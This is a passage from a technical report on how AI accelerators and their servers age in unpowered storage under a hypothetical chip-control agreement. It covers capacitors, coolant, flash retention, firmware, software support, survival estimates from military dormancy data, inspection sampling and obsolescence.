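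Capacitors are a bigger concern because no power supply works without them. The vulnerable type is the aluminium electrolytic capacitor, which contains two aluminium foils and a liquid electrolyte. A thin oxide layer on one foil is the insulator. When no voltage is applied, ions from the electrolyte can diffuse into the oxide and create defects, so the capacitor leaks current when the power returns. The voltage then repairs the oxide, and ZVEI says the leakage falls to its normal level within several hours. If the oxide is badly degraded, though, full voltage can overheat the capacitor before the repair is complete.

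ZVEI therefore advises against storing these capacitors for more than three years without testing them or "re-forming" them (rebuilding the oxide under controlled voltage). RECOM's *Storage Temperature Considerations for Electronic Components and Modules* recommends powering up old equipment gradually from a current-limited supply. Some of the damage is permanent, because the electrolyte also dries out slowly through the seal. RECOM, which makes power supplies, gives its own encapsulated modules a shelf life of ten years in ideal conditions. This is compatible with ZVEI's three-year figure, which marks when an owner should start taking precautions, while most capacitors are still usable.

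Other types of capacitor keep better. ZVEI knows of no shelf limit for solid tantalum capacitors. Some ceramic capacitors lose part of their capacitance over time, but designers allow for this, and heating above 120°C restores it. The circuits beside an accelerator mostly use ceramic and solid types, so the problem with electrolytic capacitors is largely confined to the power supplies. A technician can replace these from the back of a DGX H100, which has six and can run on four.

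Powering up the hardware once a year would keep the capacitors and lithium-ion packs in better condition, but a rule that sealed hardware must stay off would forbid it. The owner could get around this by removing the power supplies and batteries before inspectors seal the hardware, and maintaining them elsewhere.

Connectors are also worth checking, because oxide films on their contacts raise the resistance. passive-components.eu rates them as highly sensitive to storage, along with liquid-electrolyte capacitors. Unplugging the part and plugging it in again often fixes the problem, since friction scrapes the film away, but doing this for a hall full of servers is tedious.

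### Fans, coolant and optical links

Fans age mainly through their bearings, where the lubricant can thicken or creep away during years without movement. The server's speed sensors detect a seized fan at once. According to Nvidia's service manual for the DGX H100 and H200 (2025), technicians can remove a fan module by pressing a button and should fit the new one within 30 seconds so that the running machine does not overheat. Pumps have similar bearings, plus seals that may stick or dry out. A liquid-cooled hall usually has far fewer pumps than servers, because the pumps are grouped in a small number of distribution units.

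The coolant can do more harm. Many newer accelerators are cooled by liquid flowing through a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that is pressed against the chip. The liquid is often PG25, which is 25 per cent propylene glycol and 75 per cent water, with additives that inhibit corrosion. In *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a draft for the Open Compute Project (an industry group that shares data-centre designs), Yaroch and Miller say that operators may have to top up these additives over time. They also call for filtering, routine monitoring and yearly laboratory analysis. They warn against sulphur-cured rubber seals, a common kind, because these can release sulphate into the coolant and promote corrosion. In a sealed, idle loop, nobody would be filtering the liquid or correcting its chemistry.

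According to the manual for one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled network switches, prolonged storage full of PG25 coolant can damage plastic connections inside, and a unit going back for repair should spend no more than 45 days in storage on the way. Nvidia ships new switch modules without coolant, filled with nitrogen at slightly above atmospheric pressure to keep out moisture and dust. If the pressure has dropped too far on arrival, the technician refills the module to 50 pounds per square inch, waits 12 hours and checks that at least 48 remain. Filling it with coolant then takes two to three minutes. Nvidia warns that switching the module on before the loop is full can cause serious damage, so a rushed restart could destroy hardware that was still intact after storage.

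Whole racks can also be shipped drained, according to *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper* by Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues, which recommends refilling and testing them in a separate room so that a leak cannot wet equipment already in service. Dry metal parts should store well, since IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements* describes loops built mainly from corrosion-resistant alloys. Rubber seals would still harden and might leak when the loop was pressurised again.

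An inspector who seals liquid-cooled machines on the day they shut down, with the coolant still inside, may therefore do more damage than ten years of dry storage would. Leaks and blocked channels could put the accelerators themselves at risk, and cleaning or replacing thousands of cold plates would be slow, skilled work. An owner who valued the machines as a hedge would insist on draining them before they were sealed. Air-cooled H100 servers do not have this problem.

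Optical transceivers are plug-in modules that convert electrical signals into light for the fibres between racks. Their lasers wear out mainly from current and heat, so they avoid most of that damage in storage. The glue that holds the lenses and fibres in line may be more likely to fail. Single-mode fibre, the type used for longer links, has a core about nine micrometres wide, and a shift of a micrometre or two can weaken the signal. The concern about glue is an inference from how transceivers work, and storage tests might show otherwise. A technician can replace a transceiver by hand in a minute or so, but a large training cluster may have several per accelerator, so even a small failure rate would require thousands of replacements.

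### How flash memory stores and loses charge

Solid-state drives store data in NAND flash memory. Intel (2012), in a note on its own drives, describes a cell as a transistor with an extra, electrically isolated gate. To write, the drive applies a field of more than ten million volts per centimetre, which forces electrons through a thin layer of oxide onto the isolated gate. To erase, it forces them out. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the drive reads the data by measuring that voltage. A cell that holds two bits has to distinguish four levels of charge.

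Each cycle of writing and erasing damages the oxide, and Intel identifies two ways in which this damage later causes data loss. In the first, called detrapping, electrons that lodged in oxide defects instead of reaching the gate gradually escape. Detrapping speeds up steeply with temperature. In the second, defects link up into a path along which charge leaks off the gate, and this leakage depends only weakly on temperature. In both cases the cell's voltage eventually drifts past the boundary between two levels, and the drive misreads the bit. A powered drive prevents this by rewriting its data in the background, but an unpowered one cannot.

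JEDEC, the standards body of the semiconductor industry, sets minimum requirements for how long drives must keep data without power. According to Intel, the standard JESD218A requires the following:

- A consumer drive must keep its data for one year at 30°C, after use at 40°C for eight hours a day.
- An enterprise drive, the kind found in data centres, must keep its data for three months at 40°C, after use at 55°C around the clock.

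Both requirements apply to a drive that has been written to its full rated limit. The enterprise figure is shorter partly because the drive is stored at a higher temperature, and the manufacturer can also rate the drive for much more writing before the test begins.

Dell's *PowerEdge* support page says the three-month requirement applies to drives at their maximum rated endurance, though people sometimes apply it to any unpowered server drive. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns customers that they risk losing data, and possibly drives, after that time. Lightly used drives keep data much longer. Intel estimated that its 320 Series consumer drive would keep data for about 3.5 years at 30°C after using 36.5 per cent of its endurance, and for more than 25 years after using less than 1 per cent. It estimated that its 710 Series data-centre drive would keep data for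 1.3 to 1.5 years at 40°C after using about a third of its endurance.

Cool storage helps less than the usual calculation suggests, because it slows charge leakage much less than detrapping. Intel gives detrapping an activation energy of 1.1 eV, so by the Arrhenius equation it is about 16 times slower at 20°C than at 40°C, which would stretch three months to four years. Charge leakage has an activation energy of only about 0.2 eV, so the same cooling slows it by a factor of about 1.7. Intel put the leakage limit for a fully worn 710 Series drive at seven months at 40°C, which becomes roughly one year at 20°C, so leakage would destroy the data long before detrapping did.

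Both drives date from 2011, and the figures do not apply directly to current drives, which usually store three or more bits per cell and have a different cell design. An owner should assume that any data left on a well-used server drive for ten years is lost.

That loss matters little to a breakout. The operating system, training software and data can be kept on tape or hard disks outside the seals, and a technician can reinstall everything onto the same drives, because losing charge does not in itself damage a flash cell. However, a drive also uses flash to store some of its own firmware and the index of where its data is. If those fade, the drive may not respond at all, which may be part of what IBM and Dell mean when they warn of drive faults as well as lost data. The maker's tools might revive the drive, but replacing it would be quicker. Nvidia includes both the boot drives and the data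 drives among the DGX H100 parts that customers can replace.

### Boot firmware lasts much longer

The firmware that starts a server is usually stored in NOR flash, which has larger cells than NAND and goes years between rewrites. Micron's *NOR Flash Cycling Endurance and Data Retention* (2013) describes a test in which chips with almost no previous writing keep their data for 1,000 hours at 125°C. Using the same 1.1 eV activation energy, Micron converts this to 20 years at 70°C or 100 years at 55°C, and considers the estimate conservative. Heavy rewriting shortens retention, and cells that have gone through their full 100,000 cycles need only pass a test equivalent to one year at 55°C. Micron also warns of problems if an owner rewrites a chip 20,000 times in its first month and then leaves it alone for almost ten years. Operators rewrite firmware chips far less, perhaps only a few dozen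 times.

Small controllers inside power supplies, fans and network cards also store their own programs. For one of its devices, Microchip's *Data Retention* projects a failure rate of much less than one in a million over 100 years at 25°C. At that rate, 10,000 servers with 100 such chips each would be expected to have less than one chip failure in that time.

Manufacturers extrapolated all of these figures from short tests at high temperature, which could miss an ageing process that heat barely speeds up. Still, the margin is so large that nearly all boot firmware should be readable after 10 or even 20 years in a cool store.

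If a firmware chip did lose its contents, the server would appear dead, although the hardware would still be sound. A technician with a copy of the firmware could clip an inexpensive programmer onto the chip and write the firmware back, a repair known as reflashing. Some chips also hold details particular to one board, such as its serial number and network addresses, so a careful owner would copy the chips of every machine before storage, not just one of each model. By contrast, a cracked solder joint or a corroded contact needs a new part or a skilled repair.

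### Secure boot, certificates and keys

Readable firmware is not always enough to start a modern server, because the server checks that its software is genuine before running it. The software's maker signs it with a secret key, and the machine verifies the signature with a matching public key. In secure boot, the server's firmware holds a list of certificates, which are public keys vouched for by a trusted authority, and starts only programs whose signatures match one of them. Nvidia's recent accelerators check their own firmware in a similar way against a key fixed in the silicon.

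Certificates carry expiry dates, which might seem to limit how long a machine can be stored. The first of the Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 expired in June 2026. Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) confirms that the change affects physical servers as well as personal computers. It also matters for many versions of Linux, the usual operating system for AI training, because they start through a small program that Microsoft has signed.

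Windows machines kept working after their Secure Boot certificates expired. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a device without the new certificates "will still start and operate normally" but can no longer receive security fixes for the early stages of start-up. An expired certificate cannot be used to sign new software, but firmware still accepts the signatures made with it earlier. A server whose software has not changed in storage should therefore pass its own checks.

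Old firmware can prevent newer software from starting. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes a machine that stops booting after someone resets its firmware to factory settings. The reset removes the 2023 certificate, which the firmware needs to verify the start-up program on the drive. Someone who took a server out of storage in 2037 and tried to install that year's operating system could have the same problem. Fitting a new network card could also cause it, because add-in cards carry their own start-up firmware, and Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a separate new certificate for that firmware.

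Microsoft's remedy for the failed reset is a USB stick that writes the missing certificate back into the firmware. Many servers also let the owner switch secure boot off. Microsoft strongly advises against this because it exposes the machine to malicious software, but a government running an isolated cluster might accept that risk. The simplest solution is to install an operating system released before the machines went into storage.

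A dead coin cell can cause a different certificate problem. Computers on a network use certificates to identify each other, and they do check the certificates' dates against the clock. If a server starts up with its clock set to 2020, it may reject every certificate issued since then, causing logins and file transfers to fail until somebody corrects the time. On a cluster, one time server can correct the clocks of all the machines that can reach it.

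Licence checks vary by product. Nvidia's ordinary data-centre driver needs no licence server, but its software for dividing an accelerator among virtual machines does. Some cluster-management and storage products also stop working, or lose features, when a subscription lapses. Free software can do most of what a training cluster needs, so an expired licence would usually mean some days of reconfiguration. The problem would be much more serious if a future accelerator itself needed regular permission from its maker to run.

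Of the items in this section, only keys that depend on a battery can be permanently lost through the passage of time alone. Some security devices hold secret keys in battery-powered memory so that tampering erases them, but the keys are also erased when the battery runs down. If such a key protected an encrypted drive, the data on it would be lost unless the owner had a backup. A few programmable chips can also use a battery-backed key to decrypt their own configuration, and a board that relied on one would not start until someone with the original key reloaded it. The trusted platform module, the standard security chip in a server, keeps its keys in non-volatile memory and needs no battery.

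So expired certificates or a flat clock battery would probably not stop a restart after ten years. A missing copy of signed firmware, a key lost when its backup battery died, or a required licence that the maker refused to renew could stop one. An owner who checked for these three problems before storage could deal with most of them in advance, unless the agreement required someone to erase the firmware or keys.

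### The end of software support

Manufacturers eventually stop updating software for old chips. Nvidia's accelerators depend on a driver, which lets the operating system communicate with the chip, and the CUDA toolkit, which lets programmers turn their code into instructions the chip can run. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA 13.0, released in 2025, can no longer build programs for three older generations of chip, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. Volta includes the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerator when it appeared in 2017. Driver branch 580 is the last to support these chips, and Nvidia will maintain it until mid-2028, about 11 years after the V100's launch.

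Nvidia says the older chips will not "suddenly stop working". Programs built with earlier toolkits continue to run, and developers can still write new ones with CUDA 12.9 and driver 580. After 2028 that driver will still work on the same machines, but Nvidia will no longer fix its faults. Most driver branches lose support sooner, as Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* shows. Support for branch 535 ended in June 2026, and support for branch 595 is due to end in March 2027.

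Support also disappears in steps, as one piece of software drops a chip and others have to follow. *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* describes an example from PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models. Nvidia's library of neural-network routines had dropped Volta, and PyTorch's developers could not update to the new library without doing the same. But they kept a second build of version 2.11, based on CUDA 12.6, that covers every generation from Maxwell to Hopper. The same release could therefore run on an H100, which is a Hopper chip, and on Maxwell chips, which first appeared in 2014.

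If Nvidia supports the H100, which it launched in 2022, for as long as the V100, support will end around 2033. Chips sealed in 2027 and released in 2037 would then have been unsupported for about four years. The owner would install an archived operating system, driver, toolkit and copy of PyTorch, and the chips would do the same calculations as before. All of this software would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

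An archived system receives no security fixes, although a cluster with no outside connection can do without most of them. It may not work with a replacement network card or drive made ten years later, so old spares would be more useful than new ones. Researchers would probably want to use training methods invented in the meantime. Much of that code is fairly general, but the routines that determine speed are often written for particular chips, and engineers would have to rewrite them for the H100. That could take weeks or months, but they would have to do it only once for the whole stockpile, and a government could start the work in secret before it broke any seals.

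### Restarting with and without the manufacturer's help

A state cut off from the manufacturer would have to rely on what it had saved. China would be in this position if it had a stockpile of Nvidia chips and the United States blocked all support for them. Nvidia tells DGX customers to use only replacement parts it supplies, but that is mainly a condition of service. Memory modules, drives and coin cells are standard products that many companies make. Power supplies and fan modules have to fit the particular server, so the state would need to copy them, buy them in advance or take them from other machines.

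Firmware is a harder limit for such a state. It could restore a saved copy, because the old signature would still be valid, but without Nvidia's secret key it could not change the accelerator's firmware to correct a fault or accept an unfamiliar part. Some devices also block firmware older than the last version installed, so the archive has to include that version. These limits would seriously handicap a state that had prepared badly, but might barely affect one that had kept complete copies of the firmware and a few per cent of spare parts.

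The United States could order Nvidia to sign new firmware, extend driver support and share its repair procedures. That would make it much easier to recover from poor preparation. But after ten years, some parts suppliers might have closed and the engineers who knew the product might have left. Large orders for discontinued power supplies could also alert other governments, whereas spares bought before the agreement would attract no attention.

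For both states, the condition of the supporting equipment depends more on preparation than on years in storage. If negotiators wanted ageing to slow a restart, they would have to control drained coolant, spare power supplies and software archives. The archives would be almost impossible to police.

### Shelf life and replacement compared

The periods for fans, pumps, drained loops and transceivers in this table are estimates based on how those parts age. The other figures follow from the sources above.

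| Part | Shelf life without power | Replacement or repair | Effect on restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin cell | 10–12 years loose, perhaps 8–9 in a server | Cheap and widely sold, but the server has to be opened | Wrong clock and start-up prompts |
| Lithium-ion backup unit | Up to 6 years | Easy to swap | None, if the operator accepts the risk of power cuts |
| Electrolytic capacitors in power supplies | 3 years before re-forming is advisable, often 10 or more with it | Swap the whole power supply | Some supplies fail, fewer with a gradual power-up |
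| Fans and pumps | Probably 10 years or more | Fans take seconds, pumps longer | Overheating or shutdown until replaced |
| Coolant loop left full | As little as weeks for some plastic connections | Slow and skilled | Leaks or blockages that may damage accelerators |
| Coolant loop drained and filled with nitrogen | Probably 10 years or more, limited by seals | Leak test and refill | Short delay |
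| Optical transceivers | Uncertain, probably 10 years or more | Plug-in, but needed in large numbers | Missing or unreliable network links |
| Data on solid-state drives | Months to decades, depending on wear and temperature | Reinstall, or fit a new drive | Short delay if copies exist |
| Boot firmware in NOR flash | Decades | Reflash from a saved copy | Server will not start until reflashed |
| Secure Boot certificates | About 15 years for the 2011 set | Software update or USB stick | Usually none with the original software |
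| Battery-backed keys | Life of the battery | Impossible without a backup or the key's issuer | Loss of encrypted data, occasionally a board that will not start |
| Driver and CUDA toolkit | About 11 years of support for the V100, no limit on use | Install from an archive | None on the original hardware |

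## How many stored accelerators would work when switched on again

The survival fraction is the share of accelerators that pass a full-load test after storage. Without storage tests of AI chips, the nearest evidence comes from accelerators in service and from military electronics that spent years without power.

An owner can use the survival fraction to estimate how many working accelerators a stockpile would yield, and the failure rate in use to estimate how often a training run would stop. The failure rate counts failures per year among running chips, including many that a reset fixes. If 4 per cent of the accelerators in a cluster of 10,000 fail each year, the cluster has about one failure a day, even though 96 per cent of its chips run all year without failing.

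### A simple model of survival

Suppose that storage ruins a fixed share of the remaining accelerators each year, and that switching on ruins a further share. Then

survival fraction = (1 − d)^t × (1 − r)

where d is the yearly loss in storage, t is the number of years stored and r is the loss at restart. An accelerator with a corroded contact counts towards d. One that survives storage but cracks a joint when it first heats up, or that a technician damages, counts towards r.

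Two cases show how the model behaves over ten years. The values of d and r are assumptions for illustration, not estimates:

- With d = 1% and r = 5%, survival is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95 ≈ 86%.
- With d = 5% and r = 10%, survival is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 54%.

After 20 years, the same values give 78 and 32 per cent. Even in the worse case, a large stockpile would still contain many working chips.

Treating the yearly loss, d, as constant is a simplification. The loss rose with time among Sorensen's logic chips, for example. It could also fall if defective units fail early and leave sound ones behind.

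### Regrouping the working accelerators

Training software is usually written to run on all eight accelerators in an H100 server. If each has an 86 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all eight work is 0.86⁸, or about 30 per cent. If each has a 54 per cent chance, the figure is below 1 per cent. An inspector who counted only intact servers would therefore badly underestimate the number of working accelerators.

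The owner can move working accelerators out of the worst servers to replace failed ones in the others. If 86 per cent of 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers still work, about 3,700 servers are intact and hold 30,000 accelerators. Regrouping would produce about 10,700 complete servers with nearly 86,000 accelerators, and would require about 9,200 transplants. Each transplant involves unbolting a module and its cooler, fitting them to another board and replacing the thermal material. If that took two hours of labour, 100 technicians working eight-hour days would finish in 23 days.

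Failures in a real stockpile would probably cluster, because a leaking roof or a bad production batch affects many chips at once. For the same overall survival rate, clustered failures leave more servers fully intact, so the owner would have to regroup fewer working chips into complete servers.

### Failure rates of accelerators in service

The longest public record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran for nearly seven years. It had 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes Nvidia's accelerators. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. The laboratory had to rework the hardware in bulk three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards. Reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat.

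*SSH-Net* (2026) reanalyses a cleaned version of the Titan data covering 19,319 GPUs. Of these, 1,127 first failed by losing their connection to the server, and another 3,093 first failed with a memory error too large for the hardware to correct. Together they make up 22 per cent of the GPUs, or roughly four first failures per 100 GPU-years. GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet, which the cooling air reached last, did worse than those at the bottom. A 2026 blog post, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, uses only the study's survival curves for the bottom cage, which was the best cooled. It estimates from them that more than 90 per cent of the GPUs lowest in that cage survived six years, compared with over 60 per cent of those highest in it.

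Records from AI training mostly count interruptions to a job rather than dead chips. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, its leading model of 2024, it blamed faulty GPUs for 30 per cent of the failures, according to *Morphlux* (2025). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. It attributes 78 per cent of interruptions to hardware, but only 7.4 per cent to faulty GPU computation, once the top cause. The percentages imply about 50 such cases among some 670 interruptions. The engineers had fixed particular faults and quickly isolated malfunctioning GPUs.

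Many interruptions leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73 per cent of failures. But a few long-lasting errors can account for most of the lost time. On Delta, an academic supercomputer, GPU errors wasted a total of 320 GPU-hours of useful computation, and *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) attributes 91 per cent of that loss to the longest-lasting 5 per cent of errors.

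Memory may be the weaker part of newer accelerators. *Leto* also cites a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of HBM had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the previous generation, A100s with 40 gigabytes. Since the H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, the rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. An uncorrectable error usually stops a job without ruining the chip, so these counts are a poor guide to how many chips fail permanently.

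Access to repairs also affects how many accelerators stay in service. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. A state cut off from the vendor could lose those machines permanently.

A restarted stockpile would probably fail most often in its first weeks. When Meta added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had been all Nvidia, it found new faults in the memory and in the connections between the silicon dies, as well as chips that produced wrong results without reporting an error. As engineers resolved these problems, the rate of training failures fell to less than half its peak, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Old chips would have different faults from new ones, but their operators would also have to find and fix problems that appear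 only when many chips run together.

### Chips that enter storage already worn

Surplus accelerators will often have run for years before being stored. Storage stops further wear from use but does not repair a half-cracked solder joint or a thinned wire. Corrosion or brittle underfill then adds to the damage, and the first heating after storage may break a joint that would have survived in a new chip. Data from the Titan supercomputer suggest that two GPUs of the same age can enter storage in very different condition, depending on where they sat in the cabinet.

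Use also helps by weeding out chips with manufacturing defects. The owner can use error logs to identify accelerators that have had problems and leave them out of the stockpile, or at least out of the first cluster to restart.

The best evidence on used accelerators comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes 128 retired V100s that were stress-tested, installed alongside used CPUs and motherboards, and run for a year. Of the 58 incidents recorded, 50 were fixed by resets, and the other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper gives an annual device failure rate of 6.25 per cent, which is all eight hardware failures divided by the 128 GPUs. The rate for the GPUs alone was 0.8 per cent.

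That is a very low rate for retired chips, although one failure is too few to estimate it precisely. It excludes any GPUs that the stress test rejected, which in a stockpile would count as losses. Cao and colleagues kept 10 per cent extra GPUs in case of failures. The owner of a stockpile could do the same by testing everything, discarding the weak units and keeping some of the rest as spares. The cluster also ran trained models for users, which tolerates failures better than training does because one failed GPU need not stop the others.

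### What dormant military electronics show

Missiles spend most of their lives switched off and then have to work once, so armed forces have studied storage failures for decades. The largest data set is in *Dormancy and Power On-Off Cycling Effects on Electronic Equipment and Part Reliability* (Bauer, Cottrell and colleagues, 1973), a report by the aerospace company Martin Marietta for the US Air Force. The data cover 276 billion part-hours, where a part-hour is one component spending one hour switched off or nearly off. High-reliability parts averaged 0.4 complete failures per billion part-hours, and ordinary military-standard parts averaged 3.1.

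These small failure rates add up across a whole board. If an accelerator module has 1,000 components and needs all of them, a rate of 0.4 failures per billion hours gives a yearly loss of about 0.35 per cent, and a rate of 3.1 gives about 2.7 per cent. Over ten years, about 3 per cent of modules would fail at the lower rate and 24 per cent at the higher, not counting failures at restart. The count of 1,000 is an assumption, and a real module can tolerate the loss of some components, such as one of many parallel capacitors.

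Bauer and colleagues also tried to separate failures caused by storage from those caused by switching on and off. In records from the Apollo space programme, they counted six failures in storage, 19 during on-off cycles and four while the equipment was running. They estimated that one cycle did as much harm as about 375 hours of dormancy. By that measure, a single restart after ten years would add less than half a per cent to the storage losses, so r would be tiny. However, the Air Force, in its own evaluation, called the conclusions on cycling tentative. The parts were also small, and about 90 per cent of the cycling failures seemed to come from expansion and contraction, which strain a large accelerator package much more.

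The US Army commissioned a similar study of integrated circuits from Raytheon, a missile manufacturer. Malik (1978), in *Monolithic Bipolar SSI/MSI Digital & Linear Integrated Circuit Analysis*, used about 20 billion hours of storage data and a further 247 million hours at high temperature. His model predicted from 0.875 failures per billion hours, for the most carefully screened chips, to 1,178, for commercial chips with gold wires bonded to aluminium. At the higher rate, about 1 per cent of chips would fail each year, but that rate is based on high-temperature tests. He had only 268,000 hours of room-temperature data on such chips, with no failures.

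Gold and aluminium react to form brittle compounds where they are bonded together. An accelerator's solder bumps avoid that problem, though smaller chips on the board may still have bonded wires. Malik's hot tests showed no clear change in the failure rate over time, and the longest lasted two and a third years. This gives some support to a constant d, at least over that period.

Malik also found that chips with aluminium wires failed 5 to 71 times as often in operation as in storage. For chips with gold wires the ratio was 0.5 to 7.1, so at the low end they failed more often in storage. Dividing Titan's four failures per 100 GPU-years by these ratios gives a storage loss of 0.06 to 8 per cent a year. That range is so wide that failure rates from data centres are almost useless for estimating d.

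In *Reliability Factors for Electronic Components in a Storage Environment* (1977), written at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also for the Army, Livesay and Scheibner doubted that such figures could be applied from one chip technology to another. They argued that the causes of failure, and their relative importance, can differ between storage and use. Like Sorensen, they thought moisture was a greater threat to stored chips than to running ones. Smith and colleagues at Texas Instruments instead treat tests under voltage as the worst case, and so expect a chip that passes them to survive storage too. That is reasonable for damage caused by voltage, but it leaves open how moisture affects an unpowered package.

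The parts in these studies differ from an accelerator most in their packaging. Military chips of the 1970s mostly sat in sealed metal or ceramic cases, and Livesay and Scheibner wanted parts with plastic seals kept out of stored missiles. Accelerators contain many plastics and adhesives. As late as 1997, Howard and Davis wrote in *Challenges in Missile Life Cycle System Engineering* that plastic-packaged chips had "not yet been proven reliable" for long dormant storage in missiles. Later evidence is more favourable. McCluskey, Pecht and colleagues found that such chips survived up to 28 years. In *Failure analysis of electronic components after long-term storage* (2015), Zhao and Fu artificially aged simple logic chips and found little electrical change. The chips' main problem was oxidised pins, which can cause poor contact.

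Reliability records for whole missiles cover failures in any part, as well as mistakes in assembly. *Improved HAWK Certified Round Mid-Life Status Report* (Hastings and Spark, 1980) describes a US anti-aircraft missile whose early production lots lost about 2.5 per cent of their reliability a year. If d were 2.5 per cent, 78 per cent of a stockpile would remain after ten years, not counting losses at restart. This is probably too pessimistic for electronics alone, because a missile also has explosives, hydraulics and gyroscopes. Later lots took about ten years to fall to the minimum acceptable reliability, compared with seven for the early ones, mainly because the manufacturer had corrected the early faults.

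### Measuring survival by sampling

AMRDEC's *Success Stories*, from the US Army's missile research centre, describes a programme that tests about 5,000 missiles a year without destroying them and removes any that fail. Testing typically raises the reliability of the stock at each location by 2 to 7 per cent. The programme has extended the average permitted shelf life from 7.9 years at delivery to 23 years. Arms-control negotiators should therefore be wary of assuming that equipment stops working when the manufacturer's stated shelf life ends.

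The same method would work for accelerators. Inspectors would pick a random sample, run it at full load and count the passes. If 344 out of 400 passed, the estimate would be 86 per cent, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The size of the stockpile hardly affects the margin if it is much larger than the sample. If 300 accelerators were tested and all passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the stock had failed.

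These figures assume that accelerators fail independently. Accelerators in the same server have been used and stored together, so testing all 400 accelerators in fifty servers provides less information than testing 400 from different servers. The sample should also cover every production batch, storage site and level of previous use. Hastings and Spark describe a fault in HAWK missiles across a long run of serial numbers. Poor cleaning at the factory left soldering residue on the gyroscope heaters, and the heater wires corroded. A sample from other batches would have missed the fault.

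One test gives only the combined effect of d and r. To separate them, the owner would shut down and restart one group immediately, then test other groups in later years. If 95 per cent passed at the start and 86 per cent after ten years, d would be about 1 per cent a year. Each later group should contain only accelerators that have stayed off throughout storage, because powering up a chip dries it out and strains its joints, so it no longer represents the rest of the stock.

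A short test can miss faults. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook, notes that most inspection models assume a function test will reveal every failure, although a missile meets much harsher conditions in flight than on a test bench. Accelerators meet their harsher conditions during weeks of training in a large cluster. A useful test would run for at least several days, heat and cool the chips repeatedly, load the links between them and compare their output with known results. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults and silent data corruption caused 37 interruptions, and diagnosing them often required manual investigation.

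Testing every stored accelerator would be a mistake, as the Army learned from the original HAWK missile. Soldiers repeatedly took the missiles apart and tested them in the field, which caused many failures. Fewer than 65 per cent worked in practice firings, even though crews had checked them just beforehand. For the improved version, the Army stopped field testing and tested random samples at a few climate-controlled centres. Livesay and Scheibner add that faulty test equipment can send voltage spikes through the thin insulation in the type of transistor that accelerators also use.

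Under an arms agreement, any test of a sample that shows inspectors how many stored chips work would also teach the owner how to restart them. The owner would learn which parts fail first, what spares to buy, how long it takes to revive a server and which chips to leave out. Its technicians would get practice, and its planners could use the survival estimate to decide how many servers to prepare. To limit this, inspectors could run the tests themselves in another country and report only the share of chips that passed. But an owner with similar chips outside the stockpile could learn much the same by leaving some of them switched off in a warehouse.

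The owner might also want the chips to fail the test, because a low survival fraction could persuade other governments that the stockpile was harmless. It could present its worst chips or mishandle the sample before the test. To prevent this, inspectors would have to choose the chips by serial number and keep custody of them until the test was over.

### A trial that would settle the question

Nobody has measured d or r for AI accelerators, or how either depends on humidity and previous use. Researchers could get a first answer within months by finding and testing V100s that have already spent five years or more unpowered in dealers' warehouses. The V100 has HBM beside its processor, as the H100 does, and Cao and colleagues put its bulk price at about $60 in early 2026, so 400 would cost about $24,000, plus servers to run them. For comparison, they would also test 400 V100s of the same age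 that had only just left service. The researchers would have to buy complete, unsorted batches, because if a dealer had already thrown out the dead chips, the measured survival rate would be too high.

A longer trial would use H100s, whose packages run hotter and hold more memory. The researchers would first test 2,400 used H100s at full load and record their service history, then restart 400 after a brief shutdown to measure r. They would store the other 2,000 in their servers, half in dry, temperature-controlled air and half in an ordinary warehouse, and test a different 400 after one, two, four, seven and ten years. Testing 400 chips after two years would be enough to distinguish a yearly loss of 1 per cent, which would leave 98 per cent of the stored chips working, from a yearly loss of 5 per cent, which would leave 90 per cent.

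## How newer generations reduce the value of older accelerators

An accelerator undamaged by storage still loses value if newer chips can do the same work with less money, electricity or equipment. This obsolescence is better documented than ageing in storage, because manufacturers publish specifications and a large rental market prices old chips every day.

### Four ways an old chip falls behind

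Operations per dollar is the computing speed a buyer gets for each dollar spent on chips. Companies consider it when deciding what to buy. A government with a sealed stockpile has already spent the money, so the availability of better-value chips doesn't reduce what its existing chips can do.

Operations per watt is a chip's speed divided by the power it draws. A less efficient chip adds to its owner's electricity bill for as long as it runs, and a site with a fixed power supply can do less computing with older chips.

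A chip's memory capacity limits the size of the model it can hold, and its memory speed affects how long the processor waits for data. The number format is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed and halves the space a model takes up, but it makes rounding coarser. The A100, from 2020, supports 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the H100 added 8-bit, and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, added 4-bit. An A100 can store a model in a 4-bit floating-point format, but it has to convert the numbers to a wider format before multiplying them, so this saves memory without increasing speed.

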